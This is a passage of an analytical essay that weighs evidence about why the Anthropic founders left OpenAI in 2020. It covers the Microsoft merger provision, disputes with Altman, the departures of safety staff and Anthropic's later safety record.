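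Hao's reporting is better evidence that the groups existed than that Altman used the image. In the chapter, "clan" is her own word. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, an interview she gave days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, she described two main camps. One wanted to release models early and often, so that people and institutions could adapt to them, and to earn money that would pay for safety research. The other wanted to hold models back until it had tested them as much as it could. Hao called these the extreme versions, and said the same disagreement had caused the split in 2020.

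Two documents from the time, an email from Altman and an OpenAI announcement, partly support Mann's account. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in a March 2026 article republished by To Vima, quote the email, which Altman sent to the board in November 2019. He told the board that Dario Amodei had promised not to run down colleagues' projects, even ones he had no faith in. Altman was keeping the peace between people with different projects, which is close to what Mann describes. A year later, when OpenAI announced Dario's departure, it said it was also reorganising to bring research, product and safety closer together. These three groups match Mann's tribes, with product in place of startup, and they were evidently separate enough for OpenAI to see a need to connect them. Neither document shows that Altman wanted the groups to restrain one another, so Mann's memory is still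 the main evidence for that detail.

### What Microsoft got in 2019

Mann named no decision in which OpenAI put safety second. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described one in the New Yorker in April 2026. They drew on more than 200 pages of notes, which Tech Brew reports Dario Amodei made while he worked at OpenAI. The decision concerned the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

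The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. During the Microsoft negotiations, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Keeping the clause was at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

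The clause still applied despite the provision, because OpenAI could have stopped competing and helped the other project without a merger. But a merger would have been the most complete way to hand over staff, computers and models, and Microsoft would have had good reason to refuse one, having just invested a billion dollars in OpenAI. "Eighty per cent" is a figure of speech, but Amodei was right that an investor had gained power over the safeguard he cared about most.

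This is the best evidence both for Mann's claim that OpenAI put other priorities ahead of safety when it mattered and for Dario's charge of dishonesty, since Altman had agreed to the demand and then, by Dario's account, denied what was in the contract. Here the two men's explanations describe the same event. Hao connects them too. In her account, Dario took seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, so he saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal as a danger to humanity, where others might have seen ordinary executive manoeuvring.

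It also makes sense of what Dario told Lex Fridman in 2024, when he denied leaving over the Microsoft deal but said there had been many questions about how to do the deal. He could have accepted Microsoft's money and still objected strongly to this term.

But Dario stayed for another 18 months after the episode and asked for a promotion in that time, which makes it a less convincing explanation for the departure. The story also rests largely on his own notes and memory. It is hard to know what the episode meant to Mann, who had given demonstrations to help win the same investment and may never have seen the terms.

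### Distrust, power and credit

The notes help date Dario's distrust, which his public interviews left open. He wrote in them, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." He made the notes while he worked at the company, so he did not invent the complaint later to suit a competitor's story. Other people came to similar conclusions independently. Fortune (2025) mentions reports that Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, both senior executives in 2023, had questioned whether Altman was suited to his job. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz, who describe the memos of Sutskever and Amodei as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They do not claim to have found one decisive document.

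Some of the accumulated grievances are better supported than the rest. The Journal reports that after Musk left in early 2018, Dario agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Dario then learned that Altman had told the two men they could remove him if they thought he was doing badly. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever have all confirmed this second arrangement to the New Yorker, though Brockman calls it informal and Altman denies offering it in exchange for the title of chief executive. The evidence for conflicting promises on this occasion therefore does not come from the Amodeis alone.

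An earlier dispute was directly about safety. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Dario thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. Jack Clark described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to pay because staying out would be dangerous. Brockman says he wasn't serious. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about leaving. This suggests that staff could stop a plan they thought reckless, but perhaps only by threatening to leave.

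The worst personal quarrel came a few months after Dario's promotion in late 2019, when Altman called Dario and Daniela into a room and accused them of plotting against him. The Journal reports that he accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback, while according to Dario's notes he alleged a coup. In both accounts, Daniela fetched the executive Altman had cited as his source, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". The disagreement is partly about wording, because organising complaints to the board could be called a plot, politics or a legitimate use of the board.

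Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies, and their article is the most useful corrective to the founders' accounts. They accept that concerns about safety drove the departure, but they also describe a good deal of jockeying for power and credit. Dario felt that Altman underplayed his role, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. He and Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project. In March 2020 Brockman wrote a review accusing Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes, and Altman called it "tough but fair". It is unclear what those processes were. If they were checks on releases, this personnel dispute was really about safety, but it had little to do with safety if they were ordinary management procedures.

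In late 2020 Altman visited Dario at home and tried to persuade him not to leave. Dario set two conditions: he would report to the board instead of to Altman, and he would not have to work with Brockman. He did not mention safety in either condition. Reporting to the board would have freed him from a chief executive he distrusted. Because the board was responsible for OpenAI's mission, this change could have served safety as well as ambition. The condition about Brockman is harder to connect to safety.

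A memo from Dario's last weeks at OpenAI gives Mann more support. Dario divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. His complaint about priorities is close to what Mann said four and a half years later, but more moderate, since he still wanted some focus on the market.

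### OpenAI's side

OpenAI mentioned no quarrel in its announcement of 29 December 2020. It said Dario had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and that the new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Companies seldom air grievances in a farewell, so the friendly tone is weak evidence that the split was amicable. The remark about products is more informative because it matches the account in Dario's memo of where the two sides differed.

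Brockman has a different explanation, which the Journal traces to a conversation in early 2016 at the house the Amodeis shared with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé and later a member of OpenAI's board. Brockman argued that the makers of such a powerful technology should tell all Americans what was coming. Dario preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman came to see this as a core difference between the two companies. If he is right, the sides disagreed at least as much about whom to trust with the technology as about how dangerous it was.

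The case for early release, as Hao described it in 2023, is also an argument against Mann's position. If society adapts to AI only by using it, and sales pay for safety research, then releasing a model is part of making AI safe. Someone who believed this could agree with Mann that safety came first but reject nearly every conclusion he drew from that.

OpenAI also did not release everything as soon as it could. It released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it, which made money but also allowed it to cut off abusers. Several of the people who later left had worked on these releases, so the precautions may partly reflect their own influence. But OpenAI still took these precautions under Altman, and Mann's account does not allow for them.

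Altman's more recent remarks are less helpful to OpenAI. In an interview for the New Yorker article, he said that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, and promised only that the company would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". But he said this in 2026, and he was much more outspoken about the dangers in OpenAI's early years. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to her book, although just before its publication Altman had recommended the two other books about him, which he had taken part in.

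### Who led the safety work

The claim on the podcast's page that Mann left with "the entire safety team" is wrong. Paul Christiano's group is the clearest counterexample. In September 2020 it published a method for training a language model to summarise text according to people's preferences. Christiano left a few months later, but not for Anthropic. Three of his co-authors, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe, stayed at OpenAI, and in 2022 they used the same approach to build InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT.

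Mann's own phrase, "basically the leads of all safety teams", is more accurate. Daniela Amodei, Olah and Clark all led work of this kind and left to found Anthropic. Christiano, who led the team working most directly on alignment, is a large exception. Most of OpenAI's senior safety people left for Anthropic, and many others who were not safety staff, including Mann, went with them. The Journal reports that the whole group was the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others.

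OpenAI refilled the posts. Hao writes that a growing community of people worried about catastrophic AI risk supplied both companies with recruits. Funding for work on these risks passed $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. So the number of people working on safety rose after the split, and Mann's argument about the value of each extra person depends on such a rise. But the split itself probably caused little of the growth, which Hao attributes mainly to money from technology billionaires and alarm about GPT-3.

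The replacements did not necessarily have as much influence as their predecessors. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike and meant to work out how to control systems smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2%. Researchers believed that the company was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike went to Anthropic. Mann could fairly cite this as a case of OpenAI putting other work ahead of safety. It is less clearly evidence of what OpenAI was like in 2020, because by 2023 many of the senior people who might have fought for the team had been gone for more than two years.

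### Anthropic's own record

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, accuses Anthropic's founders of having sped up the race they warned about. Their work at OpenAI gives the accusation some support. According to Hao, scaling laws (the formulas that predict how models improve with size), code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback were among the projects that began as safety work and later brought OpenAI commercial success. Kaplan and McCandlish worked out the best-known scaling laws, and Dario helped develop the feedback method. Hao says many people in OpenAI's safety camp later felt that Altman had twisted their work to serve the opposite purpose, while Ellen emphasises that the founders had supplied him with that work.

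Dario might accept part of this. Hao describes Dario's position as speeding up AI development while holding back its adoption, which would explain how he could build GPT-3 and then object to the way OpenAI sold it. On that view, a company can build a powerful model quickly and still put safety first if it is slow to release the model. This has become harder to defend as a description of Anthropic. The company advertised during the 2026 Super Bowl, and by that March, the Journal reports, it was racing to sell shares to the public before OpenAI did. It has since listed on Nasdaq. Dario's memo does not explain how to measure 75% public good, but few outsiders would put the figure that high based on Anthropic's business today.

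Anthropic has also loosened its own 2023 safety policy, in which it promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. In February 2026 it dropped that promise in its original form, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, and OpenAI could have made a very similar one for giving Microsoft a say over mergers, since a laboratory that runs out of money has no influence. Joe Benton's criticism of competitive pressure applies to both cases.

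Mann's defence is that the founders expected to have to trade safety against capability but found that each helped the other. His example is Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model whose personality users liked, which he credits to Anthropic's alignment research. This is plausible, and it answers the charge that safety work is only a drawback. But it doesn't show which Anthropic puts first when the two conflict, because in his example they didn't. Anthropic's decision to hold back a consumer computer-use product is better evidence, because the company gave up something it could have sold. Developers still got the underlying capability, so the restraint was partial, much like OpenAI's with GPT-2. If one counts as evidence of putting safety first, so should the other.

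None of this is strong evidence of why the group left in 2020. Founders who sincerely wanted to put safety first and founders who only said so would face the same investors and competitors, and both would probably compromise. Suppose, with invented figures, that sincere founders had an 80% chance of compromising by now and insincere ones had a 95% chance. Someone who was 80% confident the group was sincere before learning of the compromises should still be about 77% confident. The people at Anthropic have also changed, as its staff grew from about a dozen at the start to more than 5,000 in September 2026.

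Earlier decisions are better evidence because the same small group made them under less pressure. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude publicly until March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost the chance to release the first popular chatbot, which is a lot to give up just to look careful.
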